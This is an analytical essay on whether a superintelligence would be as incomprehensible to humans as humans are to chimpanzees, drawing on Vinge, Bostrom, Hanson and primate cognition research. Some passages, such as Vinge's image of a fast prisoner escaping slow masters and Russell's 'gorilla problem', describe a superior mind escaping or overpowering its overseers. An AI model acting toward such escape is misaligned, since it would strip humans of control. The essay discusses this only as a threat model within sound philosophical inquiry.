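# Would superintelligence be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond chimpanzees?

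## The claim, where it comes from and what it can mean

The chimpanzee analogy is the claim that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. Humans decide what happens to the forests that chimpanzees live in, but no chimpanzee can follow a parliamentary debate or a mathematical proof. Several writers on the long-term future have inferred that people would be in the same position in a world shaped by superintelligence, and that its arrival would be as big a change as the rise of humankind. They usually mean artificial intelligence, though some apply the comparison to humans who enhance their own brains. Some use the analogy to claim that nobody could predict such a mind, and others to claim that nobody could understand it or imagine its life. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

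### Faster minds and better minds

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and this has become the usual definition. The fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. It excludes firms and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

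A mind could surpass humans in speed or in quality, and the difference matters for the analogy. A speed superintelligence thinks as humans do but much faster, while a quality superintelligence thinks in better ways, whatever its speed. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. To illustrate the weak form, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He could illustrate the strong form only by contrast. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life, and plainly expected the answer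 to be no.

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) used the dog example again to suggest that there might be kinds of smartness that even a very fast human brain could not reach. Some might come from larger or more densely connected networks of neurons, he thought, and others might require a different architecture. He also doubted that the line between speed and quality was sharp. A human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, so it is possible that enough speed would produce what looks like quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, which would mean that a very fast mind could work on designing a better one.

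The chimpanzee analogy requires a superintelligence that thinks better than humans, not just faster. A human mind running a thousand times faster than usual would still reach human conclusions, which other people could work through if they had the time.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's wall

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Alan Turing had made a similar prediction in 1951, saying that once machine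 thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Good and Turing said that machines would get far ahead of people, which is different from saying that people could not understand them at all. Good added the proviso, which Vinge quotes, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Such a machine could tell people at least some things about itself that they could use.

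Vinge took the further step in an essay he first presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He called the coming event a "singularity" and, as an early glimpse of the idea, quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. He thought such an intellect might come from computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

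Vinge compared humans with animals several times in the essay, for different purposes. The central passage is about pace. Animals adapt to problems and even make inventions, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world itself. Humans can model the world in their heads and run through "what-ifs" there, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime "as radically different from our human past" as humans are from the lower animals. This is a reason to expect rapid change, but not, by itself, a reason to expect change that people cannot comprehend. Vinge also remarked that Good's machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees, which is a point about whether the machine would serve people.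 His example of the fast dog comes closest to a claim about understanding, but it concerns what a dog could find out unaided.

The essay's best-known phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", describes a problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but Vinge reported that their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable much sooner, and that more and more of them felt this wall. He similarly described the singularity as a point where old models must be discarded. He said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

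He did not quite keep to this. In the last part of the essay, he described minds beyond the wall that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. He thought such an era too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds. His description is strange, but a reader can follow it.

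### What was left of the wall in 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson (1998), for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological change. Vinge noted in his replies that earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas these commentators mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson also disputed that claim. In July, in *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) had complained that the picture of humans as ants before a superintelligence "suggests a terrible failing of our sciences of mind", and he now argued that a creature capable of abstract thought could understand higher minds at least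 in a general way.

Under this pressure Vinge reduced his position to two propositions:

1. If technology keeps advancing for a few more years, people may plausibly create superhuman intelligence.
2. Once such intelligence existed, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

The second proposition is much weaker than the claim of an opaque wall. "Less understandable" allows for degrees, and it describes progress, whereas the stronger claim was about the minds behind that progress. Vinge also explained that he meant "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. If a more complicated description would be enough, somebody might be able to write it.

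Vinge wrote that the mild form of the claim was "still very credible". His intuition continued to favour the strong form, though he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. It would make decisions based on what came up from a vast unconscious organisation beneath it, much as people depend on mental processes they never notice. Such a creature would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, and Vinge called the situation "fairly imaginable".

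On 16 September, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, told the list that his two propositions placed no restriction on the form of the post-human world. He added that he liked to speculate about that world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson, replying in *Singularity*, complained that the word "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His complaint has some merit, because it is hard to name an observation that would count against the proposition unless somebody says how much less understandable the new progress would be, and to whom.

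Three days later Vinge was asked, in effect, why he did not speak of a "horizon" instead. In his answer, also headed *Singularity* (1998), he used the chimpanzee comparison again. He wrote that the innate flexibility of the human mind could accommodate earlier technological horizons, but that this time the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, he added with a smiley, between a goldfish and a human. He conceded that people who had themselves been augmented might cope with it easily. His claim is therefore about humans who have not been augmented, and he left the size of the gap open.

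### Bostrom's version

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) applied the analogy to experience. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human capacities, and they use the term "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities radically exceed those of present humans. Bostrom wrote that chimpanzees lack the means to understand what it is like to be human, including the ambitions, the philosophies, the complexities of society and the subtleties of personal relationships. He suggested that humans may likewise be unable to reach a "realistic intuitive understanding" of a posthuman's life.

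The limit Bostrom had in mind is a lack of brainpower, like the inability to visualise a hypersphere, the counterpart of a sphere, in 200 dimensions, or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. A student can still write down the hypersphere's equation and calculate its volume, though, without being able to picture it. Bostrom's argument does not require posthumans to do anything that a computer could not do in principle, or to have concepts that no finite sentence of a human language could express. He also conjectured, as a more troubling possibility, that human brains limit which philosophical and scientific truths people can discover.

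### The argument in four premises

Neither Vinge nor Bostrom set the analogy out step by step. Written as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Chimpanzees cannot understand human affairs, such as politics and science.
2. The reason is that chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans.
3. A superintelligence could exceed humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
4. A gap in intelligence of that size brings a similar failure to understand.

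It follows that there could be a superintelligence that humans would be unable to understand, along with the affairs of any world it shaped.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough to yield this conclusion. Premises 1 and 2, about chimpanzees, are evidence for premise 4. In one familiar case, a gap in intelligence went together with a failure to understand, and premise 4 extends that pattern to a case nobody has observed. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the gap in intelligence explains the failure. If chimpanzees cannot follow politics mainly because they have no language, or because they do not inherit the knowledge of earlier generations, then their case is evidence of the effects of lacking those things, and humans have both.

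Premise 3 is not true by definition. A superintelligence must far surpass the best humans, but the definition does not require the margin to be as large as the human-primate step, meaning the change from the abilities of ape ancestors to those of modern humans, including what culture added. In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that some transhumanists yearn to surpass today's geniuses by as much as humans surpass other primates. This hope is clear enough, but turning it into an estimate would require a scale on which a person could mark the chimpanzee, the genius and the machine, and then compare the distances.

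The four premises are not enough to support the further inference that the arrival of superintelligence would be a break comparable to the rise of humankind. That inference also requires superintelligence to act on the world. Humans changed the planet through their actions, and chimpanzees' inability to understand them played no part in it. A mind that nobody could understand would not change the course of history if it never interacted with anything outside itself.

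### Four things the claim can mean

"Understand" covers several abilities, and the argument works only if the word keeps the same meaning from the first premise to the conclusion. Humans could fail to understand a mind in at least three ways. A mind is unpredictable if humans could not say in advance what it would do or bring about. It is incomprehensible if humans could not understand it even with a patient explanation. It is unimaginable if they could not form a realistic idea of what it would be like to be that mind or to live in its world. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a break in history, whether in a measured trend, in the kind of thing that drives change, or in the success of existing forecasting models.

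Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a poker player who decides whether to bluff by glancing at the second hand of a watch is unpredictable to opponents who cannot see the watch. But the trick takes one sentence to explain, anyone can imagine playing that way, and poker continues as before.

Suppose a machine with no inner life printed correct tide tables by a method that no human could grasp, however good the teacher. Anyone with an ordinary tide table could still predict what the machine would print, and a port that used the machine would be like any other port.

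Some animals can sense magnetic fields. Biologists can predict how such an animal will set its course, nothing suggests that the sense can't be explained, and it is not new in nature. But nobody can realistically imagine how the field feels to the animal, if it feels like anything.

A discontinuity, or sudden break in a trend, can be predictable and easy to imagine. If a government announces a year ahead the day engineers will close the gates of a new dam, the flow of the river below, steady for centuries, will drop to almost nothing on that day. Everybody will have known when and why it would happen, and been able to picture the dry riverbed.

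The writers quoted so far make different kinds of claim. Vinge used the image of an opaque wall to claim that the future would be unpredictable, and the comparison with the rise of human life to claim a discontinuity. In 1998 he retreated to a weaker form of incomprehensibility. Bostrom claims that posthuman life would be unimaginable. Hal Finney (1998), who took part in the 1998 debate, accepted one reading and denied another. He held that the mental life of such beings might lie far beyond anything people can imagine, but that people might still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with humans.

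Writers have long used "technological singularity" to mean different things. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. He distinguished the "prediction horizon", which he credited to Vinge, from the intelligence explosion and from a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation. He observed that writers often conflate things that would probably happen in parallel but need not, and that Vinge's own essay uses several of the meanings.

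Chimpanzees understand some of what humans do. A chimpanzee in a zoo may learn when the keeper brings food and which keeper is generous, but it could never learn what a zoo is for or how the city pays for one. Anyone who argues that humans would be in the chimpanzee's position with a superintelligence has to say which of these failures humans would share.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, uses nearly the same comparison for another purpose. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he observes that humans control their environment and other species because of their intelligence. In what is called the "gorilla problem", he notes that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human lineage some ten million years ago, and asks how the gorillas feel about it now. A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times likewise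 describes a species whose descendants came to dominate the world and pushed it to the margins.

Russell's point is about power and does not depend on any of the four readings. Families whose valley a new dam will flood may know the date, understand the engineering and have a realistic idea of life after the move, but they still have to leave if they cannot stop the project. Similarly, Vinge's prisoner has a human mind that only runs faster, and the masters could understand every step of the escape if they had long enough to study it. A speed superintelligence could be dangerous in this way while remaining entirely comprehensible. The tide-table machine, by contrast, threatens no one, although nobody can understand its method. Russell's problem therefore remains even if the chimpanzee analogy is wrong about understanding, but it is not itself a reason to think that a superintelligence would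 be beyond human understanding.

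## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have politics too. In his 1982 book *Chimpanzee Politics*, the primatologist Frans de Waal described a colony at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands, where adult males gained and lost the top rank through alliances. One former leader backed a younger male's rise and gained mating opportunities from the partnership. A chimpanzee can see the allies it has to think about. Human politics and science, which Premise 1 concerns, seem to differ because they also require thinking about things nobody can see, such as a constitution or a budget deficit.

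### What chimpanzees grasp

Povinelli (2004), a psychologist who had by then run some two hundred studies with his colleagues, proposed in *Of apes & men* that humans and chimpanzees share many concepts of things they can observe, such as trees, postures and threat calls. He thought only humans also have concepts of things nobody can observe, such as forces, beliefs and gods.

In one of his experiments, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with a blindfold over her mouth. Two-year-old children turned to the person who could see them. The chimpanzees did not at first, though they learned to over many trials. Follow-up tests suggested that they were relying on visible cues, such as whether a face was showing. In another experiment, the apes learned to hook a ring to pull a platform of food towards them. When then offered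 a choice between a tool that was really connected to the food and one that only touched it, they generally treated any contact as enough.

Other experiments suggest that this line is too strict. Researchers at Emory University let a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, and the subordinate tended to go for the piece that only it could see. Povinelli replied that the subordinate could have learned to avoid food in the open when a dominant animal is about to appear. A rule like that less easily explains the results of a 2016 study in which Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tracked the eyes of apes watching videos. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* reports that three species looked ahead to where a person with a mistaken belief would act.

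*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, a 2025 paper by Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, reported that chimpanzees searching for a reward keep or change their first belief about its location depending on the strength of the evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* notes that many had considered this a hallmark of human rationality. Whether apes use what they know about other minds when they communicate is still in dispute. Two researchers reported in 2025 that bonobos point more for a partner who lacks knowledge than for one who has it. A reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, drew on larger samples and argued that adjusting communication to a partner's knowledge in this way may be specific to humans.

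A chimpanzee can therefore predict some human behaviour, but human affairs still seem incomprehensible to it, in the sense that patient explanation does not help. The best illustration is Ai, a chimpanzee whom a team in Kyoto began teaching numbers when she was five. According to Povinelli, each new numeral took her as long to learn as the one before, as if she had never noticed that every number is one more than the last. After years of matching numerals to sets of objects, she showed no sign of knowing that 1 is less than 8. She later learned to put the numerals 1 to 9 in order, but after thousands of trials with zero she still confused it with 1.

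Humans also invented zero late in their history, so lacking the concept need not be a sign of low ability. But Povinelli asks how hard it would be to teach the symbol's place in the number line to adults from a civilisation that had not yet invented it. They would presumably learn it in a lesson or two, whereas the chimpanzee Ai apparently could not learn it in two decades with good teachers.

Most of this research depends on few animals. The *EVApeCognition* dataset covers 150 publications from a leading ape research centre in Leipzig between 2004 and 2021, all of which drew their data from the same 81 apes. A failure by Ai is weaker evidence about what the most gifted chimpanzee could learn than about Ai's own abilities. Still, nobody has shown that a chimpanzee can follow even a simple scientific explanation, so premise 1 looks safe.

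### A larger brain of the ordinary primate kind

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. It has an average of 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that carries out much of our reasoning and language processing. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many neurons in total, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

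The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted brain cells in many species. Their main finding about humans, presented in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, is that the human brain has the mass, cortical volume and distribution of neurons expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate.

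A total neuron count can mislead, though. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, and the paper suggests that this large number is linked to specialised senses and movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion neurons, fewer than half the number in the human cortex alone.

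Human and chimpanzee brains may also be laid out differently. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old estimates that the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, see the larger human proportion as continuing a trend that began in a common ancestor of humans and other apes. Povinelli pointed to Todd Preuss's discovery of a type of circuitry in the human visual cortex that chimpanzees lack. The anatomy is compatible with a simple increase in size and also with a few new parts, so it cannot show what kind of difference in ability came with the extra neurons.

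### One set of tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the most direct comparison of abilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 (mean age 10) in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else do it.

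The researchers wanted to decide between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should be ahead by a similar margin on all the tasks. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, and use those skills to acquire their other abilities, then children too young for school should be ahead only on the social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

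| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the second hypothesis and no support for the first. But a large part of the social gap comes from social learning, which they measured with only three trials. Without that scale, the children's average social lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The two groups tied on causality overall, but children did better on the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, and chimpanzees did better on the fourth, using a stick to reach a reward, by 74 per cent to 23. The researchers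 conceded that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, an idea close to Povinelli's proposal.

A ten-year-old chimpanzee is most of the way to adulthood, while a toddler's brain has years of development ahead of it. Equal scores on physical tasks at these ages therefore do not rule out a large human advantage in general intelligence that appears later. The test also cannot separate inborn social skill from the effects of upbringing, because the children had already been talking for about a year.

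The battery may also be too coarse to detect much of what separates species. Other researchers have since reported that much more distant animals perform about as well as apes (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*; *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*).

Chimpanzees may even be better than people at some things. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) compared three chimpanzee mothers and their young with nine university students on a memory task. Numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, a young male called Ayumu did far better than any of the students. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa credited young chimpanzees with an "extraordinary working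 memory capability" for numerals.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students had not practised at all. When Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, both did substantially better than Ayumu had. De Waal still defends the claim of superior memory in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, saying that Ayumu can remember nine numerals with 80 per cent accuracy and that no human has matched this. Collins reviews the dispute in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and concludes that the claim fails. He puts chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, fewer than adult humans can hold.

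Either way, the result has little bearing on premise 2, because remembering where digits flashed up does not help anyone follow an argument, even if a chimpanzee can do it better than people.

### A difference in individual minds

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that other animals, including chimpanzees, can learn about relations between things they perceive, but only humans can reason about relations between those relations. A young child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. In their view, the same ability supports grammar, analogy, theories about hidden causes and thoughts about other people's thoughts.

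Several animals seem to pass a test of this ability. The animal sees a pair of identical items, AA, and must choose BB over CD. If it sees a mismatched pair, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues replied that an animal can succeed without any idea of sameness, by judging how varied each display looks. A common measure of variety is entropy, which is zero when all the items are alike and log₂ *n* bits when *n* items all differ. Sixteen different icons therefore have 4 bits of entropy, which is easy to tell from zero, while two have only 1 bit.

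The two explanations predict different results when the displays contain fewer icons. Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on sets of 16 icons, and all four learned the task. When the researchers cut the samples to two icons, the people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when the icons differed, as we would expect if the baboons had been judging variety. Four participants are very few, but the pattern is specific enough to be hard to explain another way.

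Penn and colleagues thought that language alone could not explain the human ability. They cited a man who had lost the ability to produce or understand sentences but still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other minds. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language sometimes invent gestural languages with their own grammar. But apes with decades of symbol training have never mastered grammar, and they reason about hidden causes no better than untrained apes. A small experiment from 2026 is consistent with this record. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* found no evidence that two macaques or the bonobo Kanzi, who had learned an extensive vocabulary of symbols, used the order of a sequence to interpret an ambiguous item, as people do with language.

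The man with aphasia is weaker evidence than he seems, because he had used language for most of his life before losing it, and it may have permanently shaped his mind. Penn and colleagues accepted that this was possible, but asked why language should transform human minds and no others. Lupyan (2008) suggested in *Taking symbols for granted?* that systems of external symbols might produce the gap.

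In another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf argued that the gap looks like a sharp break only because the species most closely related to humans have died out. He also thought it premature to reduce the gap to one trait. His first point seems right. If Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* were still alive, the abilities between ape and human might form a series of small steps, but chimpanzees would be no better at science than they are now.

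Cantlon and Piantadosi also locate the difference in individual minds, but they don't attribute it to a special new ability. They argue that humans have a greater capacity to store information and to pass it between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that an increase in quantity can produce differences in kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example in its entry on uniquely human cognition: an animal must remember at least four items to recognise the pattern ABAB, so a species that can remember only three will never detect it, however long it practises.

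This theory explains why humans are ahead in so many areas at once, why apes often manage the simpler versions of a task, and why specialists can each argue that a different ability is decisive. Its weakness is that a broad capacity can be used to explain almost any result unless researchers measure it independently of the tasks it is meant to explain.

### Knowledge that no individual could assemble

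The second explanation is that most of the difference lies outside the individual. Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists behind the 2007 test battery, wrote with Hannes Rakoczy that a human child who grew up alone on a desert island would have adult cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises a similar view held by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations, and has less to do with innate intelligence than people suppose.

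The mechanism that separates humans from chimpanzees is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a ratchet, because copying preserves useful improvements for others to build on. Improvements can accumulate this way into things no single person could invent, such as a smartphone. People don't need to understand why a technique works. If they tend to copy whoever is most successful, good designs will spread and bad ones will disappear. After many generations, a community may have tools that none of its members could have invented or can fully explain.

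Populations can also lose knowledge they have accumulated. Tasmanians lost complex tools, and researchers think this happened because their population had too few people to learn from. If that is right, their technology became simpler with no change in their brains.

Chimpanzees also have culture, and more of it than most researchers thought. *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture*, a 2026 report from Germany's Max Planck Society, describes 28 wild chimpanzees in Uganda that researchers followed for more than two years. The researchers recorded 366 occasions on which one animal closely watched another, involving 69 different behaviours, most of them related to food. Earlier work across Africa had identified 39 cultural behaviours. The team could not directly test whether watching led to learning, but young animals watched experienced ones and paid special attention to difficult skills.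 *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. But modern chimpanzees still crack nuts in much the same way as their ancestors did.

Even cumulative culture may not be unique to humans. When people reintroduced bighorn sheep to areas that had lost them, the animals did not migrate at first. Over several generations they travelled further and became better at reaching fresh grass. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) concludes from such cases that human culture is special because it has no evident limit. Sheep can improve a migration route only until it is as good as it can be, whereas people keep finding new things to improve.

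This revision brings the two explanations closer together. The entry on cumulative culture suggests that an open-ended culture may require the ability to set new goals, to combine ideas into larger structures and to reason by analogy, which is one of the abilities Penn and colleagues say apes lack. A culture can hold more knowledge than any of its members, but it still needs members with certain mental abilities.

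A puzzle-box experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers gave the box to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. It had three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Some of the animals learned the first two stages from others, but only children reached the third by copying. A report in the newspaper Dawn presented the result as a sign that sharing knowledge may be the key difference between people and chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite it as evidence that the third stage demanded more information than the animals could process. The result fits both interpretations because copying a long sequence requires a willingness to learn from others and enough memory to hold the sequence.

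### Modern brains and late progress

History is a better test. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old and come from people with brains roughly as large as those of people today. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and steam-powered industry less than 300 years ago. For about 96 per cent of the species' existence, all humans lived by hunting and gathering.

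This delay would be very odd if a better individual mind were enough to produce science. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace faced a version of this problem in the nineteenth century. De Waal recounts that Wallace respected the people without writing whom he met in Southeast Asia. He could not see why natural selection would give them brains nearly equal to those of learned Europeans, so he appealed to a world of spirits. Cumulative culture offers a simpler explanation. A brain that can learn language, hunting and the customs of a group can also learn calculus once somebody has worked it out.

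The first explanation could still hold if the brain went on evolving after it reached its modern size. The human braincase did become rounder over time, and fossils would not show changes in the connections between neurons. Such changes may well have mattered to what people were doing 50,000 years ago, but they are a poor explanation of farming. Farming began independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, among populations whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier, so the same mutation would have had to appear in each of them within a few thousand years. In addition, children of hunter-gatherers who go to school learn to read and do arithmetic as other children do.

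The delay is weaker evidence for the cultural explanation than it may appear. Small, scattered groups would accumulate knowledge slowly, and larger ones with writing would do so faster, which matches the broad course of events. But nobody knows how large or well connected most prehistoric populations were, so the theory could also have fit a much shorter or longer delay. The climate of the last ice age may also have held back farming. The record does show that a modern brain is not enough to produce modern science.

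The apes that grew up among humans had teachers, symbols and years of attention, but they still did not acquire grammar or the idea of zero. Living in a human culture is therefore not enough to produce these abilities either.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 attributes chimpanzees' failure to understand human affairs to their lower intelligence. Lower intelligence does explain why they never begin to understand. Whether Penn and colleagues or Cantlon and Piantadosi are closer to the truth about the cause, a chimpanzee's mind lacks something that an ordinary human child has, and without it, language and inherited knowledge can't help the chimpanzee much.

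Much of the gap between a chimpanzee and a physicist comes from knowledge that humans built up over thousands of generations, so the individual brain does not account for all of it. An adult from 100,000 years ago would have understood a physics lecture no better than a chimpanzee would, but the same person, if born today, could grow up to give the lecture.

The support for premise 4 is therefore narrower. The chimpanzee's case shows that an explanation is useless to a mind that cannot understand its language or concepts, but not that a mind that can understand both would be equally helpless before a more intelligent one.

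Whether humans face a similar limit depends partly on which account of the difference between individual humans and chimpanzees is right. If the decisive change was crossing a threshold of ability, humans are already past the one that stops chimpanzees. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that greater capacity alone turned differences of degree into differences of kind, a mind with much greater capacity than a human's might detect patterns that no human could hold in mind, just as an animal that can hold only three items can never see the four-item pattern ABAB. But people, unlike the animal, can write down what they can't remember.

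## Whether a step of that kind could happen again

### From none to some

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to the chimpanzee analogy on the grounds that a species can begin to use language only once. He argues that two changes from zero to one, from having none of something to having some of it, separate modern humans from chimpanzees. Humans acquired a symbolic language in which they can state and improve theories, and they began to build on the technology of earlier generations. In his view, later progress, however large, can only add to these abilities.

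Vinding's examples come mostly from science. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets with great accuracy, so a greater mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists went from knowing nothing about evolution to a detailed account of the history of life, and nobody can make that discovery a second time. Energy is another example. Chimpanzees harvest none beyond the food they digest, while humans harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine civilisation might multiply the human figure many times over, but Vinding would count that as an increase in something humans already do.

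The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, holds that if there was ever a singularity in human history, it came when humans evolved complex symbolic reasoning. He thinks that *Homo sapiens* before that point could not have understood modern life at all, whereas people today can say a good deal about the world ten million years from now. His example is a "Matrioshka brain", a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and runs on its energy. Naam can calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and he knows that signals between two such brains could not travel faster than light. Because their resources would be finite, he also expects the patterns of information inside them to compete and evolve, with parasites among them.

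People can learn much more from these constraints about what such a brain could not do than about what it would do. Naam's remark about early humans also needs Vinding's qualification that they presumably lacked teachers rather than potential.

Vinding's argument rules out a repetition of the same step, but a different one could still happen. Several changes in the history of life could happen only once, such as the first photosynthesis and the first nervous system, and none of them prevented later changes. For example, the step from no brain to a brain could never be repeated, but language still appeared afterwards.

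The astronomical example is also weaker than it looks, because a tiny gain in accuracy came with a very large change in concepts. In the late nineteenth century, Newton's theory already predicted the planets' positions extremely well. The best-known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein removed the discrepancy with a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. But physics students learn the new concepts every year, so the example gives little support to the view that the next big change must be beyond human understanding.

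### Goldfish and abstract thought

Vinding also draws on Robin Hanson's reply, in the 1998 debate, to the idea that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson thought that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. In his view, goldfish can't understand humans because they seem to lack abstract thought, which humans have. He rejected the idea that every creature is baffled by anything much more intelligent than itself.

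Hanson pointed out that the best theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from much more restricted ones. He counted humans as general. He granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but saw little reason to think that people could not develop these concepts or have them explained. For example, researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers in just a few years of serious work. He also thought that limits on individuals matter less than they seem to, because groups already manage systems too complex for any one person.

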